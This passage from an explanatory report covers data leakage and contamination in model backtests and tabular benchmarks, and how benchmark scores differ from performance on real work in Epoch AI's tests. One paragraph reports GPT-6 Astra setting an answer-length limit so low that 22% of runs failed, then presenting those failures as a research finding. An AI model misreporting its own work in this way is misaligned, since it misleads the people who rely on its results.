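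One of the four, GPT-5.5, did show a drop of 0.078 when compared with forecasts that older OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. But only 60 questions fell on one side of the cut-off. Also, in the experiment with the two Qwen copies, the drop at the cut-off was about twice the true average gain from leakage, partly because the planted reports had made the model worse on later questions. The 0.078 drop is therefore better evidence that GPT-5.5's backtest leaks than of the size of the leak.

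For backtests of trading models, *The New Quant* (2025) recommends training only on data published before a strict cut-off for each test period. This keeps later information out of training, but few testers can retrain a leading model. A model whose training data ends early enough may also be too outdated to show how a current one would forecast.

### Test tables in the pretraining data

Tabular foundation models pretrained on real tables face a similar risk. *FlexTab* (2026) compared its roughly 300,000 pretraining tables with 158 test tables. Eight of the test tables had exact matches, and a search for close resemblances raised the total to 25. A temporal split does not prevent this problem, because the pretraining data may contain the whole table, including the rows after the cut-off date.

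Overlap between training and test data can make a comparison unusable. *TabSTAR* (2025) left out two rival models for this reason. One of them, CM2, had been trained on more than 2,000 public datasets, many of which were also in the paper's benchmark.

Overlap doesn't always produce a visible advantage, though. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) identified a model whose pretraining data overlapped with two of the test datasets. The model ranked fifth of nine foundation models on both, which was also its median rank across the benchmark. With only two datasets, a small advantage would be easy to miss.

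Models pretrained only on synthetic tables, as TabPFN originally was, can't have seen a real test table in pretraining. But their developers may have used public benchmark scores to choose between versions, which would give the chosen version a milder advantage on those benchmarks.

General language models that predict from tables are at greater risk, since the web is full of copies of popular datasets. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier research showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many of these datasets word for word, yet it found only one paper on tabular language models that explicitly addressed contamination. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) proposes testing a model's prior knowledge with multiple-choice questions about variants of a dataset, and notes that a model can benefit from exposure to a dataset even if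 it can't reproduce a single row. A company can avoid the problem by testing on its own unpublished tables.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

A clean benchmark can still mislead if its tasks differ from the user's. This is closer to domain shift than to drift, since the difference can exist on the day a model comes out.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments, and grades them by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65% of the required points. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, had reported scores of 98% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar environments.

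Such benchmarks can miss mistakes like one Astra made in a pilot experiment. It set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models' successors and four others. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

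In the October round, models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that needed judgment. The passage of time can't explain that difference, because the models did both kinds of task in the same round. The models' ranking can also depend on the task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that, among the previous versions, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which widens the gap between test scores and performance on real work.

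Epoch's averages are rough because the October round had only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model's strengths also vary by field in larger tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, despite its weakness in software engineering. An employer could rely on one overall ranking only if models' scores on its own work rose with their benchmark scores, as accuracy on new data did for many image models.

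Benchmarks that imitate paid work narrow the difference but don't remove it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three and expected progress on them to correlate with real usefulness. But because the tasks were well defined and largely self-contained, Brand and Burnham concluded that a high score would not mean a model could do a whole job.

Researchers can also keep the type of task roughly the same and vary how familiar it is. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is nearly ten years old, and its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. Mantell and Stewart note that the sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel. Astra's higher win rate in the sequel gives no sign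 that it relied on memories of the original, but the easier setting could hide a modest effect.

A firm can separate the two problems with its own records. Suppose a law firm's model scores 90% on a public legal benchmark, 70% on the firm's confidential cases from the year before the model's cut-off and 66% on its cases from the year after. The 20-point drop from the benchmark to the earlier cases comes from the change of task or from memorised benchmark answers, because the period is the same. The 4-point drop between the earlier and later cases comes from drift or harder cases, because the model was not trained on the firm's files.
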